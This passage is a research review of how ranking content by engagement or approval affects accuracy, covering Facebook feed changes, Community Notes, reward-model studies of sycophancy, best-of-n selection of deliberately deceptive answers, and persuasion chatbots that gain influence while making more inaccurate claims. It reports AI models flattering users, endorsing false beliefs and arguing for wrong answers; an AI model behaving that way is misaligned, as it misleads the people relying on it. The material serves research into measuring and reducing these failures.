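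The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 1.5%. Chiou and Tucker also checked for an existing downward trend by pretending the change had come in November rather than December. This gave an apparent fall of about 20%, which was not statistically significant but was larger than the effect they were testing. They measured traffic rather than accuracy, so the quick recovery of savvier sites could mean either that those sites improved their posts or that they found another way to get the algorithm to promote them.

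### "Meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed the aim of its feed. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends and family, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to show that Facebook was also worried about a decline in comments and original posts.

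The new measure, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Facebook adjusted the points for how well the people knew each other. In tests, time on the site fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users found content from close friends more trustworthy and meaningful than content from distant acquaintances.

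But people comment when they are angry as well as when they are interested. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook had classed every comment as significant, together they would have counted as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

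Political parties described the same pressure. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violence were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula favoured. By the summer of 2018, surveys showed many users thought their feeds had got worse.

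A standard A/B test could not have predicted all of this, because users with the new feed and users with the old one see posts by the same publishers and parties. Once Facebook gives everyone the new feed, those publishers have a reason to write differently, and the posts change. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models the related feedback loop between popularity-based ranking and users' behaviour.

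The effect on news traffic is less clear. Hagey and Horwitz report that traffic to BuzzFeed fell by 13%, to ABC News by 12% and to Breitbart by 46% in the first half of 2018. Chiou and Tucker compared Facebook with Twitter until March of that year and found no clear effect of the change on referrals, though their margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 19%. CJR's *Fake news, clickbait still doing well after Facebook algorithm change* (2018) describes an early study by the media-monitoring firm NewsWhip, which found that real news, clickbait and obvious misinformation were all doing well after the change.

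### What happened when Facebook stopped counting anger

Facebook introduced emoji reactions alongside the like button, and from 2017 each reaction counted as much as five likes. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reconstructs the later changes from leaked documents. An employee had warned early on that favouring controversial posts could encourage spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

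| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

After the final cut, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active. Nieman Lab (2021) observes that, despite years of internal argument, there was no trade-off between reducing this content and keeping users active.

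People clicked the angry reaction 429 million times a week, against 63 billion likes, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have been worth only about 3% as much as likes. Angry reactions could still affect what people saw because they were concentrated on certain posts, and the feed shows only the highest-scoring posts.

This is some of the best evidence that removing a reward for one kind of response can reduce false content, though the newspaper reports don't say how large the reduction was. At the same time, Facebook also raised the value of "love" and "sad" reactions to two likes and stopped counting single-character comments, and the published accounts don't separate the effects of these changes. The result came from Facebook's own researchers, but they had no obvious interest in flattering the company, since they were writing for colleagues rather than the public.

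Facebook's formula also favoured a post if people were likely to share or comment on it further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health topics similarly limited the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020. When its integrity team proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", even though the change was meant to correct MSI.

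Facebook's penalties for bad content failed because post scores had no upper limit. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems identified as harmful. An average post scored a few hundred points, but a few reached a billion, and half a billion points still put a post at the top of the feed. To bring such a post down to an ordinary level, Facebook would have had to divide its score by more than a million. A cap on scores, or a rule that excluded the post altogether, would have avoided the problem.

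Since then Facebook has also reduced news and political content more generally. In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) concludes that the company's algorithm changes made news less visible. Showing less news may remove some false stories from people's feeds, but it can also remove accurate reporting, so it is not evidence that the remaining content is more truthful.

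### Asking Twitter users what they wanted

Facebook and YouTube used surveys to correct their rankings, but outsiders could not see what would have happened if surveys alone had decided the rankings. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter without the company's involvement. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

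Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the latest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). They also made readers feel worse about that side. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A company looking only at time spent would have missed people's dissatisfaction with the political tweets.

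Milli and colleagues built a third list from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person said they most wanted to see. This list was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what people said they wanted to see thus reduced one bias of engagement but may have strengthened another, a preference for agreement similar to the one Shapira and colleagues describe in people who rate AI answers.

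Many tweets had tied scores because participants could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell considerably and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. The candidates came from a pool of only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen by Twitter's algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might get different results. The study, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025, did not check whether the tweets were true.

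A 2026 experiment went further by changing what people saw. Researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a "diversified" feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts and more to constructive discussion (Northwestern University, 2026). They analysed roughly 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. This is independent evidence that a feed can be both more civil and just as enjoyable, although toxicity is a different problem from falsehood.

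### Community Notes: agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, which began at Twitter as Birdwatch and is now run by X, takes a different approach to biased raters. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. The system selects notes that appeal to people who have disagreed about earlier notes, rather than simply those with the most votes.

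In simplified form, it models each rating as

average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The system estimates all these quantities from the pattern of ratings, without needing information about anyone's politics. The final term accounts for approval that comes from a shared viewpoint. A note's helpfulness is the approval that remains, and X publishes only notes whose helpfulness is high enough.

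Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to one side. Note A, which mocks the other side, wins approval from 95% of the majority and 35% of the minority. Note B, which calmly cites a source, wins approval from 75% of each. In an ordinary vote, A wins by 83 votes to 75. If the two sides count equally, A averages 65% approval and B averages 75%, so B wins. Recruiting more raters from the majority would increase A's lead in the ordinary vote but wouldn't change the equally weighted result.

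Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at Twitter, reported in *Birdwatch* that people who saw notes chosen in this way were less likely to reshare the posts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), working outside the company, estimated in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that reposts fell by 46% and likes by 44% after a note appeared. However, reaching agreement takes time, and a note can't undo the spread that happened before it was published.

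In *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccination*, Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) judged 97.5% of a sample of 205 published notes to be entirely accurate. This independent check gave an impressive result on a divisive subject, but it does not show how much of the accuracy came from the ranking method, because volunteers may have written mostly accurate notes to begin with. Comparing published notes with rejected ones would help show this.

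The method corrects for bias that differs between groups, but not for errors that both groups share. An accurate note can also fail because one side refuses to accept it. Most proposed notes never gain enough agreement to appear, so many misleading posts have no note.

After announcing that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, Meta began testing its own version of Community Notes there in 2025, starting with X's published code. In July 2025 X began a trial in which AI systems write notes and people still rate them. This closely resembles best-of-n sampling, with divided human raters in place of a reward model. Using divided raters should make it harder for a note to succeed by appealing to only one side. But the more notes AI systems write, the more likely they are to produce a false one that people on both sides find convincing.

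## Best-of-n with the preference model behind Claude 2

Click records rarely show whether the winning message was true. Researchers who study AI answers can ask questions with known answers, let a reward model choose among draft answers, and check whether the chosen one is true. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind at Anthropic in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used the reward model (Anthropic calls it a preference model) behind the company's chatbot Claude 2 to choose among up to 32 drafts.

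Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They measured three kinds. Feedback sycophancy means praising a text more when the user claims to like it than when they claim to dislike it. Answer sycophancy means changing a factual answer to fit the user's guess. Mimicry sycophancy means repeating a user's mistake, such as crediting a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath. In one assistant, accuracy fell by up to 27% when users tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The companies had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the raters' choices.

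### What the raters rewarded

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which paid raters chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when the other features were equal. On new pairs, the regression predicted the raters' choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

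No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, although an assertive tone sometimes mattered more. Raters also favoured responses that GPT-4 had labelled truthful. Truthfulness and matching the user's beliefs conflict only when the user is wrong.

Selection can magnify an effect of this size. A feature that raises an answer's chance of winning a pairwise comparison from 50% to 56% adds 0.24 points to its score on the Bradley–Terry scale. If half of a model's drafts have the feature and the drafts' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, about 60% of the answers selected by best-of-16 will have it.

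Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) re-examined the raters' role in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They covered hh-rlhf, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

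| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters have only a weak preference for agreement, often in cases where agreement is appropriate. In hh-rlhf, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time, excluding ties, though this comparison doesn't hold other qualities equal. The hh-rlhf figures are compatible with the earlier study, but the interpretation differs. If raters mostly reward agreement with users who are right, a reward model may still learn to favour agreement in general, including with users who are wrong. That would be prediction error rather than rater error, and better-balanced data could reduce it. The Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims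 look more like rater error.

### Choosing among 1 to 32 drafts

Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each prompt with a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. They then used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32 answers. Anthropic had trained this reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness.

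For comparison, the researchers made a truth-prompted version of the same reward model. They left its weights unchanged and placed a short exchange before each conversation. In this exchange, the user asks for an honest answer and tells the assistant to ignore the user's opinions or mistakes, and the assistant agrees.

Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as n rose, but best-of-n with the ordinary reward model consistently produced more sycophantic answers than with the truth-prompted one. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, say that feedback sycophancy rose under best-of-n in these experiments. Sharma and colleagues also tracked all three kinds of sycophancy during reinforcement learning, in Claude 2 and in an older assistant trained with a different reward model.

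| Kind of sycophancy | Best-of-n, Claude 2 reward model | Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning, older assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Rose, according to Papadatos and Freedman | Rose | Rose |
| Answer | Fell | No rise reported | Rose |
| Mimicry | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

These results show that selecting for approval doesn't always make answers more sycophantic. They fit the covariance theorem, under which selection can increase or decrease sycophancy depending on which of a model's drafts score highest. Agreement with the user was only one of several things that affected the reward model's scores, and on many prompts a correct answer may have scored highest for other reasons.

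The truth-prompted model shows that a reward model can be flawed even when answer sycophancy falls as n rises. Given the same drafts and a few extra sentences in which the user asked for honesty, the same reward model chose less sycophantic answers. It could evidently detect some of the difference, but gave it less weight without that request. Adding the request is very easy, so it is a natural first remedy.

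Mimicry sycophancy fell under best-of-n but rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, even though both used the same reward model. The two processes started from different language models, and reinforcement learning also used a broad mix of other prompts whose effects could carry over. A developer therefore can't assume that a safe result with best-of-n predicts a safe result from reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues infer that earlier stages of its development probably contributed.

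### Persuasive answers to 266 misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model against false answers written to persuade. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from a published set of trick questions and a podcast on health myths, and the rest from GPT-4. They sorted these into eight difficulty levels by the probability of truth Claude 2 assigned to each claim. The easiest level includes the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun looks yellow from space.

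For each misconception, they instructed the helpful-only model to write a subtly deceptive paragraph supporting it. They generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that scored highest with the reward model used to train that language model. They compared it with a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right," and with a truthful paragraph from the same language model explaining why the claim was false.

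The Claude 2 preference model scored the deceptive paragraph higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation higher than the deceptive paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the deceptive paragraph higher 45% of the time.

The comparison was uneven by design, because the false paragraphs were each the best of 4,096 samples and the researchers describe no such selection for the truthful ones. The best of 4,096 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. The 95% figure also comes from comparing a full paragraph with a single unexplained sentence, which a rater might reasonably find unhelpful. The figure shows that a persuasive falsehood can beat a poor true answer, and the drop to 45% or less shows how much an explanation helps.

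Each level has about 33 misconceptions, so the 45% figure represents only about 15 of them, and sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 62%. Any true claim included in the list by mistake would also tend to be placed in the hardest level, because Claude 2 would give it a high probability. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the claims may be true. The hardest level includes the claims that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that processed food has made human diets worse, both of which are at least debatable. If the reward model made the same factual errors as Claude 2, it could also favour a false answer without any bias towards the user.

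The researchers also asked paid workers to choose between the deceptive paragraphs and the explained corrections. Five people judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 choices. They had no internet access and were told not to check facts elsewhere. They tended to choose the truthful answer, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had not stated the misconception themselves, so they had less reason than a real user to defend it. They might have done considerably better with a search engine, so the result applies to unaided judgment.

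In a last experiment, the deceptive model again wrote 4,096 drafts for each misconception. A few drafts refuted the misconception despite the instructions. The researchers compared the Claude 2 reward model with a perfect judge that picks a truthful draft whenever there is one. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model's choices were sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the perfect judge.

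The perfect judge fails only when no draft is truthful, so its results imply that at least one truthful draft was available for about 25 of the 33 hardest misconceptions. The reward model selected a truthful draft for about eight of these and an untruthful one for the other two-thirds or so.

Selection could still have improved on a random choice. If only one draft in 1,000 were truthful, a random choice would be truthful 0.1% of the time, while a perfect judge choosing from 4,096 drafts would find a truthful one 98% of the time. A reward model that reached 25% would do far better than chance and still pick a false answer in most cases. Across all 266 misconceptions, selection with the Claude 2 reward model did reduce sycophancy, though the truth-prompted version reduced it more.

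### Reward gaps on individual prompts

An average can hide prompts on which selection does harm, as in Yano and colleagues' experiments. In 2026, Shapira and colleagues looked for such prompts by measuring the reward gap separately for each one. In their prompts, a user either adds a wrong guess to a factual question or challenges a correct answer by asking whether the assistant is sure. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can.

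For each prompt, a language model was instructed to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 correcting the user. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters and all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. On 30–40% of prompts, the supporting answers had a higher average score than the correcting ones. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

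The researchers then divided the prompts by the direction of the gap and ran best-of-n with a different language model, which was not instructed to agree or correct. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. The same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers, so the gap was likely to predict the results to some extent. But it was measured on one language model's answers and predicted how sycophancy would change in another's, which makes it useful as a warning before deployment.

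This may explain the earlier mixed results. Suppose 40% of a model's drafts are sycophantic on every prompt. If selection raises that rate to 60% on a third of prompts and lowers it to 25% on the rest, the overall rate still falls to about 37%.

Shapira and colleagues note that their instructions to agree or correct may also have changed the tone of the answers, so part of the gap could reflect a preference for encouragement or confidence. They also didn't control for length, and companies often use larger reward models than the ones they tested.

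Newer reward models have the problem too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, most of them at or near the top of a public ranking. They kept only questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the right answer when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. Unlike the test with misconceptions, this design largely rules out the explanation that the reward models couldn't identify the right answer. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more flattering, suggests that larger commercial systems can have the problem too.

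Replacing human raters with AI judges may not help. Shapira and colleagues say their results support using feedback from explicit rules or other models, which might avoid the raters' biases. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that three chatbots acting as judges chose the more sycophantic version of an answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Reward models chose it about as often as people did, though they often disagreed with people on individual pairs of answers. The test used 100 questions that expressed an opinion. The chatbots are now more than a year old, so current judges may behave differently.

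### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty changes the score as follows:

corrected score = r − λA,

where r is the reward model's score, A is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. They derive the smallest λ that prevents preference training from making a model more sycophantic than it was to begin with:

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀),

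where β is the optimization pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over the original model's agreeing and correcting drafts. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is necessary.

For example, let β = 1, and suppose that 30% of drafts agree with the user and score 1, while the rest correct the user and score 0. Training without a penalty would raise the share of agreeing drafts to about 54%. The formula gives λ = 1, which cancels the advantage and keeps the share at 30%. Now suppose half the agreeing drafts score 2 and half score 0. Their average is still 1, but λ rises to 1.43, because training boosts the highest-scoring drafts most strongly.

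Among all trained models that meet the condition, this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the result of uncorrected training, so in theory it disturbs the other effects of training as little as possible. It keeps sycophancy at its original level, so a model that was sycophantic before training will remain so unless developers use a larger penalty. Best-of-n would need its own value of λ because it uses only the ranking of drafts.

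Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman as support. Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activity, to recognize sycophantic answers, then subtracted the probe's score from the reward. They scaled the penalty so that, on average, it varied 75% as much between drafts as the reward did.

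The test used 300 poems. A language model gave feedback on each poem when the user expressed no opinion, claimed to like it, or claimed to dislike it. The gap is the percentage of poems that got warmer feedback than the neutral version when the user claimed to like them, minus the same percentage when the user claimed to dislike them. For example, 80% and 30% would give a gap of 50 percentage points. An assistant that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap near zero. As n rose to 32, the gap grew when the ordinary reward model chose the feedback and shrank when the penalized one did.

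This supports penalizing agreement in general, but it doesn't test the formula for λ. The probe gave graded scores rather than a yes or no, and the penalty applied whether or not the user was mistaken. The best-of-n test covered only feedback on poems, so it can't show whether factual answers became more accurate.

A penalty for one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a penalty for length. Its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but it expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. A penalty for agreement could have side effects of its own. Among responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, Lamparth and colleagues found that those taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter,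 so penalizing agreement might favour longer answers. They advise developers to test any such correction under best-of-n or training and to track length, confidence and sycophancy together.

The penalty also depends on a reliable agreement detector, and selection tends to favour sycophantic answers that the detector misses. Suppose 40% of drafts agree with a user's false belief and the detector misses one in twenty of them, so 2% of all drafts agree and escape the penalty. If these outscore every correction, the chosen answer will be sycophantic about 8% of the time with four drafts, 48% with 32 and 99% with 256. Shapira and colleagues warn that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality, and that an answer can support a belief merely by leaving facts out. Probes like Papadatos and Freedman's can be brittle, and they require access to the reward model's internal activity.

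Even a perfect agreement detector doesn't show whether the user is right, so penalizing all agreement would also punish answers that correctly confirm what a user believes. Developers can restrict the penalty to training questions with known answers, but in ordinary use a system would have to identify false beliefs itself. When Fein and colleagues used a linear probe to try to remove the reward models' bias towards agreement, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also losing helpful agreement or causing other harm.

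## Political chatbots that choose the most persuasive of 12 or 20 replies

The reward model behind Claude 2 scored answers largely by whether people would approve of them. A political campaign might prefer a reward model that predicts which answers will change people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built one and used it to choose a chatbot's replies in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, December 2025). The paper covers three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

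### How the system chose each reply

Each participant rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

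They then trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict, from a conversation so far, how persuasive it would turn out to be. In the second experiment, a chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one that this reward model scored highest. The third experiment used 20 candidates per turn.

Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned chatbots to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. They tested selection, fine-tuning, both and neither on two of Meta's open models, the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

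GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, these scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The sample came from only one of the 19 models, and the method counts true but one-sided claims as accurate.

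### More persuasion, slightly less accuracy

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model (Llama) | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.26 points, not significant | +4.89 points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of an older one (August 2024) | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

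Selection raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It also led to about one more inaccurate claim in every 45. Accuracy fell much more with OpenAI's ordinary updates to GPT-4o, which the company did not present as training for political persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that selection added only 0.63 points on average on commercial models, with no gain in the second experiment and 0.80 points in the third. The third experiment's larger number of candidates explains little of this difference, because the best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, only about 15% further above the mean than the best of 12.

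The researchers suggest as a possibility that commercial models give more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. This fits how best-of-n works, since the gain is proportional to the spread of the drafts. If nothing else differed, the smaller gain would mean that commercial models' replies had about 27% of the spread of Llama's. But the gain would also shrink if the reward model were worse at ranking replies that were already good.

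Fine-tuning also started from successful conversations but had a different effect. One likely reason is that some conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, so the training examples included many ordinary arguments. The reward model could average out such differences between participants over tens of thousands of conversations. Fine-tuning may have improved accuracy because the smaller Llama learned to imitate GPT-4o, which was more accurate and probably wrote many of the examples.

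The two methods' effects on persuasion showed no sign of interfering with each other. If their effects on accuracy also add up, a Llama model with both would be about 2.6 points more persuasive than the original and 2.7 points more accurate. A developer could then make up for the accuracy lost to selection by improving the drafts, without changing the reward model.

### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the chatbots' persuasiveness to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. They compared eight sets of instructions, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain request. Across the eight sets, each additional claim was associated with 0.30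 points more persuasion.

Selection also favoured replies that made more claims. It added 1.15 claims per conversation on the Llama models and 0.32 on the commercial models in the third experiment, though the smaller increase was borderline statistically significant.

At 0.30 points per claim, however, 1.15 extra claims would add only 0.35 points of persuasion, about 15% of the gain from selection. An extra claim may persuade more in conversations that contain few claims. If it doesn't, the reward model must mostly have selected for something else, such as better-chosen arguments or a more convincing tone. Density is therefore a better explanation of why some instructions worked than of why selection worked.

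Accuracy tended to fall as density rose. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate. Under the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, 78% of them accurate. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that models may run out of reliable facts. For example, a chatbot with only eight solid facts about bus fares would have to use weaker material to make 25 claims.

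The pattern was strongest in the most persuasive conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations whose combination of chatbot, instructions, training and personal information was predicted to persuade best. These moved people by 15.9 points, against an average of 9.4. They contained 22.1 claims each, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7. Reply selection was only one of the factors combined, so the 29.7% figure does not measure its effect.

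### False claims as a by-product

Dense conversations could persuade because of their false claims or despite them. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, and its persuasiveness fell by 0.73 points, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the first explanation, because the instruction added only about one false claim per 40 claims, too few to make much difference even if false claims were unusually persuasive.

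The researchers compared all the experimental conditions and found that those with more false claims were not significantly more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. They conclude that the false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims. False claims may still have had an effect, however. If a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, a chatbot that runs out of facts can still become more persuasive by inventing some. Training a reward model on the resulting changes of opinion would then do little to make it score true claims above false ones.

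Later experiments support this reading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with elite debaters, professional canvassers and other people over 18,978 conversations. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

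The researchers also limited some chatbots to a debater's message length and writing speed. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the chatbots lost their whole advantage over debaters who had practised against them. This is better evidence than a correlation that the number of claims affects persuasiveness, although the restriction also changed the length and speed of messages.

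### Belief change as a target

In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation, and the researchers used the two ratings to score the chatbot. The reward model learned from these scores, not from judgments in which raters could mark an answer down for a visible error. A false claim could lower the score only if it made the participant less willing to agree.

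Selecting replies for belief change, rather than approval, should favour arguments over sycophantic agreement. A reply that simply endorses what the user already thinks may win approval, but it will not persuade a user who disagrees with the chatbot's assigned position. Flattery might still make the user more receptive to an argument.

A campaign may care more about what people do than about what they believe. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions. In one of their two experiments, the chatbots raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But how much a version of the chatbot changed opinions was only weakly correlated with how many signatures it won (0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other). Of the eight instructions tested, the one to give information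 about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for winning signatures. A reward model trained on signatures might therefore put less weight on replies dense with information, and so do less harm to accuracy, but nobody has reported testing one.

Changes of opinion also fade. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The 2026 field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* suggests that the effect may be small from the start outside paid surveys. A reward model trained on ratings collected minutes after a conversation cannot learn which arguments have a lasting effect.

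### AI persuaders assigned true and false answers

Political claims are often hard to settle, so other researchers have used quiz questions with known answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people to answer ten questions while a partner argued for the right answer to some and the wrong answer to others. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for persuading them.

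People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%, so Claude had more influence in both directions. By these figures, and assuming that people's trust stayed the same, Claude's advice would improve overall accuracy only if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time.

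However, participants came to trust Claude less. At first, they followed its recommendations about 13 points more often than those of human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers. After participants stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader did not make them warier. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 misled people more often than human persuaders did but had no significant advantage when arguing for the truth.

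In a November 2026 paper, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues), people were much slower to lose trust. Participants discussed five science and reasoning questions with an adviser. On the first four, the AI adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

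Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted to their adviser's record. In one experiment, the last question was one they had confidently answered correctly. An adviser that had always been right before then talked 67% of them out of the right answer, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When participants were unsure of the last answer and had received no feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of them.

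The two papers may have reached different conclusions because Liu and colleagues paid people for correct answers, which gave them a reason to scrutinize the advice, while Jones and colleagues did not. Jones and colleagues also found that some people who rejected wrong answers still trusted the adviser enough to follow the next recommendation.

The researchers told the AI adviser to argue for wrong answers, but participants could not tell whether it was mistaken or deceiving them. Even after four wrong answers and full feedback, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale.

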